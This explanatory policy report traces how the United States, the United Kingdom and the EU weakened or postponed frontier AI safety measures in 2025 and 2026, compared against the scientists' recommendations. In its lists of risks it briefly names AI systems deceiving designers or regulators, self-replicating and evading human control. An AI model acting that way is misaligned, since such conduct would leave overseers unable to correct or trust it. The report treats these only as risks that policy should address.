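# The 2025 rollback of AI safety measures that scientists had recommended

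## What scientists asked for and what governments had adopted by January 2025

Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union adopted their first measures aimed at the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States required developers to report on their largest training projects, the British and American governments set up public institutes to test models, and the EU passed a law with special duties for the makers of the most powerful models. Prominent AI scientists had publicly asked for measures of this kind. From January 2025 governments began to reverse some of them. President Trump rescinded President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Later that year the British and American governments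 dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, and under the amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

The day before Trump's rescission, 19 January 2025, is the natural baseline for judging what these decisions undid and whether the loss matters for extreme risk. Extreme risk here means large-scale misuse of AI or an irreversible loss of human control over it.

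### The scientists' list

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest list of requests. Twenty-five researchers published it in the journal Science on 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Their co-authors include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the late Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. Almost the same group had released a shorter version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), as a preprint in October 2023. The group describes the Science article as a consensus paper, but also writes that researchers lack consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The list therefore has the considerable authority of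 the people who signed it, but it does not show what the field as a whole thinks.

Most of the requests concern frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The scientists expect these models to have the most hazardous and least predictable abilities. They ask governments to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

Much of the list follows from a limit of pre-deployment evaluations, in which a developer or an outside body tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release, for instance by checking whether it can break into computer systems or help someone make a pathogen. A model that fails at these tasks may still succeed in a slightly different setting, or after someone has enhanced it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but cannot reliably rule them out, so any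 decision that relies on finding none needs a large safety margin.

The scientists wanted national institutions with strong technical expertise, the authority to act swiftly and far more money than governments planned to give them. The University of Oxford's press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The two bodies do very different jobs, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the scale the scientists had in mind.

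Such institutions need to know what developers are doing, which the paper calls "government insight." Whistleblower protection would let employees report dangers without fear for their jobs. Incident reporting would require companies to tell regulators when something goes wrong. Developers would also register key facts about each frontier model and its training data with the state throughout the model's life. Monitoring supercomputers would show who has the hardware to train the next one. The most intrusive request is that developers give outside auditors on-site access, "white-box" access to the model's internals, and permission to fine-tune it (train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses), all from the start of development.

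The paper puts the burden of proof on the developer, because tests cannot establish that a powerful model is safe and governments may not build enough expertise in time to judge for themselves. The developer would write a safety case, a structured argument made of falsifiable claims and the evidence for them. In it, the developer would identify the hazards, describe the mitigations, show that the system will not cross certain red lines and model the possible outcomes. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already write safety cases. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts and auditors to assess each case, run their own evaluations, and hold the developer liable if its claims later turned out to be false.

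The Science paper calls rigorous risk assessment for frontier systems an open problem. If nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a highly capable model, requiring one amounts to a ban until research catches up. Some of the signatories accept this. Russell, speaking after a scientists' meeting in October 2023, said of developers who cannot demonstrate safety that "they cannot build or deploy their systems", as the Center for Human-Compatible AI reported in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The Science paper takes a milder position. It argues that a developer can more easily show that a system is safe when its abilities are limited, so the requirement would burden weak models little and strong ones heavily. On that view, people who disagree about how capable AI will become could still agree on the rule.

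For the same reason, the authors preferred policies that would automatically impose strict requirements when AI reached specified capability milestones and relax them if progress slowed.

The scientists want developers and owners of frontier models to be legally liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm that foreseeably follows from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could circumvent human control, they want governments to be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, halt development or deployment, and require security that can withstand a hostile state's hackers. The other measures depend on this security because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) can run the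 model without following the rules that bind its developer.

Because laws take time, the paper calls on companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. These are promises to take specific safety measures if a company finds specific red-line capabilities in its systems. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help with a biological weapon, the company might promise to withhold it until named safeguards work. The commitments should be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and regulators should use the best of them in writing standards for all companies. The paper also calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It describes this share as comparable to spending on capabilities but gives no calculation.

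In the preprint, Bengio and colleagues had already asked for registration, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, liability, licensing powers, if-then commitments, the one-third share and access for regulators to advanced systems before deployment. The 2024 version added safety cases, the burden of proof and auditors' access from the start of development. In it, they also warned governments not to stop at making companies report the results of "voluntary or underspecified" evaluations shortly before release. Biden's order, signed between the two versions, fits that description fairly well. Developers had to report the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), but the reporting section did not itself require them to run any.

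The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, led to similar requests. At the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, participants recommended mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. They also recommended monitoring of large data centres, independent audits, the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line, and the same one-third share for safety. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting in March 2024, lists the red lines: self-replication or self-improvement without human approval, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, seriously damaging autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about any of these. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public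 Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting in September 2024, calls for a "high-confidence safety case" before developers deploy models above set capability thresholds.

These statements show that scientists kept making the requests and that Chinese scientists shared them. They are weaker as independent confirmation because the signatories overlap. Six of the nineteen people who signed at Ditchley also wrote the Science paper, and Hinton, who did not sign at Ditchley, signed in Beijing and Venice, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

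### The baseline on 19 January 2025

Only the United States had requirements already in effect. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing models above a threshold of computing power to report on their training runs, the protection of their weights and their red-team results. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to declare them. The Commerce Department sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed making the reports quarterly in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

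In addition to these duties, seven companies in July 2023 and eight more that September voluntarily pledged to let independent experts take part in testing their systems before release and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as a bridge to government action. The American and British safety institutes also depended on companies' consent because neither could compel a company to hand over a model.

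The EU had adopted the most extensive requirements. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. They must also notify the European Commission of the model, as the Commission explains in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but under its original *Article 113*, the first chapters applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, with fines on their providers later still. On 19 January 2025, no company yet had to comply with Article 55. The Act also has a gap at the stage that worried the scientists most. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) points out in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*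 that the Act does not cover models still in research or development, before anyone places them on the market.

The table below pairs each request with the closest measure in the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU, where the later reversals took place. It omits China, which had its own rules. "Enacted" means that a duty was already law but did not yet apply.

| Recommendation | Nearest measure on 19 January 2025 | Where | Status |
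|---|---|---|---|
| Expert institutions with authority and ample funds | AI safety institutes, without power to compel developers | US, UK | Voluntary for companies |
| Whistleblower protection | Article 87 of the EU AI Act, which extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act; nothing in the reporting section of Order 14110 | EU | Enacted, from August 2026 |
| Incident reporting | Reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act | EU | Enacted, from August 2025 |
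| Registration of frontier models | Reports on training runs and weights under Order 14110; notification to the Commission | US, EU | Binding in the US; enacted in the EU, from August 2025 |
| Monitoring of supercomputers | Declaration of large clusters under Order 14110 | US | Binding |
| Deep access for outside auditors from the start of development | Pledges of external testing before release, to the White House | US | Voluntary, and much shallower |
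| Mandatory risk assessment | Evaluation and mitigation duties under the EU AI Act | EU | Enacted, from August 2025 |
| Requirements that tighten at capability milestones | Thresholds of computing power that triggered reports under Order 14110 | US | Binding, but tied to computing power and to reporting only |
| Safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers | None | None | Absent |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | General liability law, with no rule written for frontier developers | None | Absent as a specific rule |
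| Readiness to license or halt development | None; Order 14110 required reports, not permission | None | Absent |
| Security against state-level hackers | Reports on protective measures (US); company pledges; "adequate" cybersecurity (EU) | US, EU | Reports binding in the US; EU duty enacted; no state-level standard |
| If-then commitments | Companies' own scaling policies | Companies, several countries | Voluntary |
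| One-third of AI research budgets for safety | Pledges to prioritise research on societal risks, with no figure | US | Absent as a target |

All the duties in the table that were binding on companies and already in force came from one section of an executive order. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and Trump revoked this one the next day.

However, section 4.2 of the order did not stop a company from reporting an alarming test result to the Commerce Department and releasing the model the following week. Revoking the order would deprive the government of information it might have used to intervene by other means or to write better rules.

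Governments had never adopted the measures marked absent, so these were not among the protections lost in 2025, even though scientists had recommended them. Even if Biden's order had stayed in force, it would not have required American developers to obtain a licence, produce a safety case or meet a security standard designed around state-level attackers.

### Matching measures and actual influence

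The dates suggest that the most important measure in the table, Biden's Executive Order 14110, did not come from the scientists' advice. The preprint came out in the last week of October 2023 (the Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), is dated the 24th), and Biden signed the order on the 30th. Six days is far too short for a paper to shape a long order that many departments had to carry out. The administration had also been drafting the order for months. The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), wrote on 21 July 2023 that a broader executive order was in development, and the White House repeated this in September. Some of the substance also predated the preprint, since the companies' pledges of July 2023 already covered outside testing and the protection of model weights.

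The Science version came later still, in May 2024. By then the order was half a year old, the two institutes existed and EU negotiators had long since agreed the text of the AI Act. Bengio and colleagues describe the guidelines and regulations that the US, the EU, the UK and China had introduced as already in place.

Scientists may still have had influence, because they had channels other than this paper. Biden met AI experts and researchers in San Francisco in June 2023, according to the White House, though its fact sheet does not name them. Bengio went on to chair the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The Venice signatories credit the two intergovernmental summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul, with the creation of the safety institutes, and scientists had lobbied publicly before both. There is also a likely common source, which could explain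 why a scientist's recommendation resembles a clause in an order. The preprint cites earlier research on AI governance for nearly every measure it proposes, and officials could read the same research.

By January 2025, governments had adopted none of the Science paper's most distinctive requests, which were the burden of proof on developers, auditors' access to the inside of models from the start of development, and the one-third share of research budgets. The requests that did have counterparts, such as reports on training runs and testing before release, were those that many people outside the group also favoured. This is at most weak evidence that the paper itself had little influence, because governments often adopt only the easier parts of the advice they receive, and the pattern would look the same if the paper had persuaded them to do so.

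Scientists can therefore fairly be said to have "helped win" the measures of 2023 and 2024 in a modest sense. Well-known researchers argued publicly for state oversight of frontier models while governments were creating it, and their reputations probably made it easier for ministers to treat extreme risk as a respectable subject. Showing that a given provision exists because scientists asked for it would require drafting records or testimony from the officials who wrote it.

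The phrase also misleads if it suggests that the scientists were satisfied with the measures governments could undo in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call these measures important initial steps, but note that compliance was often voluntary and that the rules applied in few countries and left out military systems and models still in development. They write that these plans "fall critically short" given the pace of progress in AI. Philip Torr, one of the co-authors, said in the University of Oxford's press release that it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

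## How to tell a rollback from a change of name

A government can weaken a measure without repealing it. It can postpone the measure, stop funding it, transfer it to another body, or leave it unchanged while advances in the technology make it less effective. It can also announce that it is weakening a measure and then change very little. Political scientists described these possibilities long before governments regulated AI, mostly in studies of welfare and environmental policy. Their categories help to distinguish a rollback from a change of wording. A rollback here means any act or omission that leaves an adopted measure weaker than before.

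### How policies weaken

*Dismantling public policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes four strategies. *Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan, 2020) explains that they differ in whether politicians decide to dismantle a policy and whether they want the public to notice. In active dismantling, politicians openly cut or repeal the policy and may claim credit for it. In arena shifting, they also make a decision but avoid attention by moving the whole policy elsewhere, for instance to a lower level of government, perhaps with a different budget. In dismantling by default, they make no decision and leave the policy at its old level while outside conditions change, so that it protects people less. A measure that expires because nobody renews it also fits best here, although the definition refers to failing to adjust a policy, not failing to renew it. In symbolic dismantling,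 politicians announce cuts but do not make them. They may rename the policy or commission a report on it instead.

Symbolic dismantling can mislead anyone who counts announcements. Gravey and Jordan traced EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016 and found many demands for dismantling but no significant dismantling. In 1992 the British government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, asked the European Commission for a list of laws to remove. The Commission's list contained 20 proposals for new laws but no laws already in force. The British government then drew up its own list, with 37 existing directives and regulations. Anyone judging by that list would have expected a large rollback.

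A policy can also weaken while appearing unchanged. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, challenged a scholarly consensus that the American welfare state had survived its critics. He argued that most programmes had survived but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. One cause was drift, in which a policy's effects change while its structure stays much the same. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the example of the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. They also describe conversion, in which people redirect an existing rule or body to a new purpose. For example, Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations later persuaded federal courts to use it against trade unions.

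Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, list drift and conversion beside layering, in which new rules are added on top of old ones, and displacement, in which new rules replace old ones. Mahoney and Thelen take the list from Streeck and Thelen but differ from Hacker on when each type occurs. Hacker expects drift where officials have little discretion in applying a rule, while Mahoney and Thelen expect it where officials have a lot. Béland and Powell, who study social policy, caution that such terms often describe a change without explaining it. The terms can classify what happened to AI measures, but explaining the reversals requires separate evidence.

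Drift is also hard to apply to AI, because the technology changes so fast that almost any fixed rule drifts. A computing-power threshold that covered only a handful of models in 2023 may cover many ordinary ones three years later. If every such case counted as a rollback, the word would apply to nearly all AI regulation. A workable rule is to count drift as a rollback only when officials were presented with an update, a renewal or a budget request and refused it or failed to act on it. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2019) similarly treats drift as a deliberate form of policy change only if policymakers consciously choose not to make the revisions that would have prevented it.

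### Five questions, in order

Each duty or power needs to be judged separately, because an order or agency usually contains several and different things can happen to each. The questions cover first what the law required, then what people actually do, and then any substitutes. Substitutes come last so that an attractive one doesn't distract from what it is supposed to replace.

1. Was the measure binding? The answer depends on who had to do what on 19 January 2025 and what would have happened if they had refused. Governments cannot roll back a proposal that they never adopted, such as the Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports. The end of a voluntary scheme is a real loss if companies were doing something because of it, but usually a smaller one, since they could have stopped at any time.

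2. Is its legal basis intact? Repeal is the obvious thing to look for, but expiry dates, amendments and new start dates matter as well. The repeal of one legal instrument does not always end a duty, because another statute may support it. A postponed duty has an intact text and no present force, so neither "intact" nor "repealed" describes it.

3. Does the activity continue? Money, staff and published output are the evidence, and each can mislead on its own. A steady budget may pay for different work. A steady headcount may hide the departure of the few people who can test for biological risks. A testing body may publish less simply because companies lend it unreleased models in confidence. The workload matters too: Galvin and Hacker mention the US Department of Labor, whose capacity to enforce the law declined as the workforce grew faster than the number of inspectors.

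4. Has its scope narrowed, and on which risks? Conversion shows up here. Suppose an agency stops studying biased hiring software but keeps testing whether models can help someone make a biological weapon. Job applicants have lost something, while protection against extreme risk is as it was. If the agency had dropped its tests for loss of human control instead, the verdict on extreme risk would be quite different. The same check applies to the companies, models and stages of development that a measure covers.

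5. Has anything replaced it, and is the replacement stronger or weaker? A replacement can be broader and weaker at once. Policy & Politics' *Policy dismantling and its ripple effects on local policy-making* (2025) summarises a study of local childcare programmes that compensated for a dismantled policy. The researchers compared the programmes by density (their scope and target population) and intensity (their generosity and regulatory structure). Some programmes admitted more groups, such as adolescent parents, and some relaxed the requirements for childcare centres. For an AI measure, density would mean the developers and risks it covers, and intensity would mean how much it demands and whether anyone can enforce it. The replacement must also do the same job. A research grant does not replace a duty to report.

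These questions are mostly about rules and activity, but one can reasonably argue for judging by effects instead. Hacker urged scholars to study the outcomes of rules as well as the rules themselves. Knill, Tosun and Bauer measure the expansion and dismantling of policy by outputs, meaning the policies a government adopts. For extreme AI risk, outcomes offer little guidance, because a year without a catastrophe is compatible with good rules, bad rules or luck. Money, staff and published work can at least be observed, although they are poor substitutes for knowing whether a measure reduces the danger.

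### A worked example

Imagine a Model Testing Office with 100 staff and an annual budget of $30 million. A statute requires the country's eight frontier developers to send it the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and the office can fine those that refuse. It also tests models that developers lend it voluntarily. Parliament then repeals the reporting duty and renames the office the AI Progress Office. Its staff and budget stay the same. Six of the eight developers promise to keep sending results, but only on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

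| Question | Duty to report test results | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|
| Was it binding? | Yes, with fines | No |
| Is its legal basis intact? | No, parliament repealed it | Yes, the statute that founded the office stands |
| Does the activity continue? | In part, with reports from six developers instead of eight | Yes, with the same staff, money and number of published tests |
| Has its scope narrowed? | Yes, the office receives nothing on loss of control | No |
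| Has anything replaced it? | A pledge, which is weaker: fewer developers, fewer risks and no fines | Nothing needed replacing |

Only the reporting duty has been rolled back, not the testing. The damage is worst on loss of control, where nothing replaced the duty. On misuse, having six of eight developers probably preserves less than three-quarters of the old protection, because a developer with an alarming result has the strongest reason to keep quiet about it, and that is the result the office most needs to see. Much of the value of a legal duty is that it applies even when a company would rather not comply. The testing could also suffer later if the office had been using the reports to decide which models to ask for.

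### Two errors of judgment

A journalist who noticed only the new name might write that the country had abolished its safety testing, when the same people are still running the same tests. Journalists covering the renamed British and American institutes could make the same mistake. Still, a new name is worth following up, because it may be an early sign of conversion. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to their book on institutional change, complain that scholars tend to understate change or to treat all of it as minor adjustment. After a renaming, the question about scope matters most, and it is worth asking again a year or two later.

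The office can no longer make any developer send it anything, even though it is still fully staffed and its budget is unchanged. A minister might make the opposite error by citing the staff and budget as proof that the country had lost nothing. An institution can survive for a very long time after losing power. Mahoney and Thelen describe how a Liberal government curtailed the powers of Britain's House of Lords in 1911 and how later governments changed its membership, yet the chamber survived.

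An agency's power can also grow without a new statute. Mahoney and Thelen describe how Congress created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in a deliberately weak form in 1964. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law broadly, which created one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Someone who had read only the statute would have badly underestimated the commission, so the question about activity is separate from the one about legal basis.

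### Why the date of the check matters

The verdict on the invented office depends on when someone checks. The day after the repeal, the pledge does not yet exist and the loss of reporting looks total. Six months later, six developers have signed it and the loss looks partial. Two years later, three of them may have stopped sending results. An early check catches repeals, which usually take effect quickly, but it misses replacements that legislators are still drafting and tends to miss drift and conversion. Mahoney and Thelen point out that gradual changes often become visible only over a longer period than most scholars examine, and Béland and Powell relay the advice that any analysis of change needs to state its time frame.

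Every case below is assessed as of December 2026, almost two years after the baseline. That gives governments time to adopt replacements and budgets time to reflect new priorities. It is still early to judge conversion, so a finding that a body has kept its purpose is more provisional than a finding that parliament repealed a duty.

Comparing only two dates can also mislead when duties were scheduled to start later. The EU's rules for high-risk systems did not apply in January 2025 and, because the EU postponed them, do not apply in December 2026 either, so the comparison would show no change. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect between those dates and would look like a gain, although legislators had scheduled them before January 2025.

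The better comparison is with what each measure would have required by December 2026 if nobody had changed the timetable that stood in law on 19 January 2025. The EU's rules for many high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, so their postponement counts as a rollback. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule, so they count as neither a gain nor a loss. A replacement law that starts only in 2027 does not yet fill the gap.

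## The US order of 2023: what its revocation ended

Executive Order 14110 filled 36 pages of the Federal Register. Most of them gave federal agencies instructions on subjects such as visas, hiring and the labelling of AI-generated images, and only a few paragraphs created duties for AI companies. President Trump revoked the whole order, but the effect varied greatly by provision. Companies no longer had to report on their large training runs. Guidance that agencies had already published stayed in place, as did a national security memorandum that President Biden had signed as a result of the order.

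### Reports on models and computing clusters

Under Section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

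Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and to report the results of red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, which bears directly on loss of control.

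The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but the threat of prosecution would probably matter.

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model exists. The order therefore set interim thresholds in computing power, which a company can estimate in advance. A model fell under the duty if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the calculations that a chip performs. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the difference, but a specialised biological model needs far less computing power than a general one, and a small model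 might still help someone design a pathogen.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, were joined by links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly used then, so about 100,000 of them would have reached the threshold.

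A short calculation shows how the two general thresholds fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity. At an assumed but realistic 40%, the same run would take about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered sites where a company could train a reportable model in roughly a month. Training a biological model at its own, lower threshold would take about 17 minutes on such a cluster at full capacity.

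Each duty also covered cases that the other missed. On a cluster one-tenth as large, training a general model to the threshold would take about 116 days at full capacity. The owner would not have had to declare that cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. The order allowed for this by directing the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly. When Trump revoked the order, he ended that instruction too.

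### Cloud customers, DNA orders and federal agencies

A foreign developer can rent computing power instead of buying chips. The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. These provisions relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and built on an order about foreign cloud customers that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended.

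Another provision concerned companies that make DNA to order. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may need to buy pieces of its genetic material, so these companies can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. The order directed the White House science office to write a framework for this screening, including ways to verify that it works. Federal agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security would stress-test the screening and report the results every year. These rules did not bind laboratories that took no federal money, and the framework could only encourage suppliers to take part.

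Much of the remaining safety section called for guidance and studies. NIST had to write guidelines for secure development and red-teaming. The Department of Energy had to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, had to assess the risks from AI every year. Officials also had to take steps towards making security guidelines mandatory for infrastructure operators.

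The order required the budget office to write rules for the government's own use of AI. Each agency would have to appoint a chief AI officer. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would also have to follow minimum practices such as checking data quality, monitoring the system in use and offering human review of adverse decisions. These rules matter to someone whom an algorithm wrongly denies a benefit, but they do little about extreme risk because they don't restrict what developers train or release.

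### What happens when a president revokes an order

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. When a later president revokes it, the instruction ends, but what agencies did while it was in force is not undone. Published guidelines remain published, and final regulations remain law until the agency repeals them, which normally requires giving notice and inviting comments. Regulations that were only proposed were never binding.

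On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Order 14110 along with dozens of other Biden-era orders and memoranda (Federal Register, 2025). Section 3 required two White House officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate."

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started another review, this one only of AI. It required the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to examine all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). These reviews would have had little purpose if the revocation had already cancelled those actions.

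The timing of the revocation limited the damage. Most of the fixed deadlines in the order's safety section fell within 270 days of its signing, by late July 2024, so agencies had almost six more months to finish any late work before Trump took office. The revocation did most harm to ongoing tasks: the companies' reports, updates to the thresholds, and the yearly infrastructure assessments and DNA screening reports.

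### What became of each provision

The clearest loss was the reporting duty. The Commerce Department was no longer instructed to demand reports on models or computing clusters, and there is no public sign that it kept demanding them. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a future president could order the reports again, though most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

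On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed giving the duty a firmer basis by writing the reports into its existing regulations on industrial surveys, according to the notice in the Federal Register. The law firm Steptoe adds in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* that companies would also have had to answer the department's follow-up questions. The department had not finalised the proposal when Trump took office a little over four months later, and no final rule appears to have followed.

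The duty could disappear in a single day partly because the previous administration had not finished the rule. A final rule would probably have outlasted the order, since it would also have rested on the Defense Production Act. Trump's officials would have had to repeal it separately, though they could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime.

The cloud checks were also still only a proposal, which the Commerce Department had published in January 2024 but not finalised a year later. The revocation removed the instructions on AI training and foreign resellers, and with them the prospect of a safeguard. Trump's own order of 2021 still supported basic identity checks on foreign customers.

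DNA screening is harder to classify as a rollback. The White House science office issued the framework in April 2024. In an order on biological research of 5 May 2025, Trump told the office to revise or replace it within 90 days but kept the central idea that federally funded laboratories should buy only from suppliers that screen. He also wanted tougher enforcement, including the possible loss of federal life-science grants for up to five years. On paper, this was a stronger measure than Biden's. But the office missed the deadline, and the delay counts as a rollback for as long as it lasts, because it leaves laboratories with only a framework that the White House has marked for replacement.

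Order 14179 required the budget office to revise the two memoranda that Biden's officials had issued in 2024, and in April 2025 the office replaced them with two new ones. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, and minimum practices still applied to uses that the office now called "high-impact," although the new memoranda contained much less about discrimination. Some of these duties never depended on Order 14110. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses.

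In October 2024, Biden signed the national security memorandum that Order 14110 had called for. It made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for testing companies' models. An accompanying framework forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Trump did not revoke the memorandum in Order 14148, but gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend which to rescind. The White House announced no rescission in the months after that deadline. That is only weak evidence that agencies still follow the memorandum, because presidents can change national security directives without telling the public.

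| Provision of Order 14110 | Position on 19 January 2025 | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs, weights and red-team results | Binding | Trump revoked the instruction to require them | Ended |
| Reports on large clusters | Binding | The same | Ended |
| Regulation for quarterly reports | Proposed | No final rule appears to have followed | Never took effect |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed | The AI-specific instructions ended, while Trump's order of 2021 remained | Never took effect |
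| Yearly risk assessments for critical infrastructure | Required of agencies | Trump revoked the instruction | Ended as a duty under the order |
| Guidance on testing and secure development | Largely published, voluntary | The published documents survived the revocation | Continuing as voluntary guidance |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Framework issued in 2024 | Trump ordered a new version in May 2025, and the science office missed the deadline | Replacement ordered, then delayed |
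| Rules for federal agencies' use of AI | Binding on agencies | The budget office issued new memoranda in April 2025 | Replaced |
| National security memorandum | In force | Trump left it off the revocation list and ordered a review | Continuing after the revocation |

For extreme risk, the first two rows matter most, because these were the only duties already binding on companies in January 2025.

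### The order of June 2026

For the next sixteen months, the federal government had no general substitute for the reports, although some developers had agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre. Trump planned to sign a new order on advanced AI in May 2026 but cancelled at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), which also mentions reports that prominent technology executives had objected. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) dates the planned signing to 21 May and cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns.

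Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It is unclear how much the order had changed since the May draft. BGR and SiliconANGLE both call it a scaled-back version of that draft, but an editor's note in Katherine Pompilio's article for the legal site Lawfare, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026), describes it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The journalists may have had different drafts in mind, or the wording may be almost the same except for an important number, such as the length of a review period.

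The new order takes up three pages, and most of it concerns cybersecurity. Agencies must strengthen their own systems, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with the industry to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Section 3 contains the closest thing to a successor to the reporting duty. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a process with these steps:

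1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold on it, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models."
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
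4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The government cannot force a developer to take any of these steps. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. Order 14110 had not required one either.

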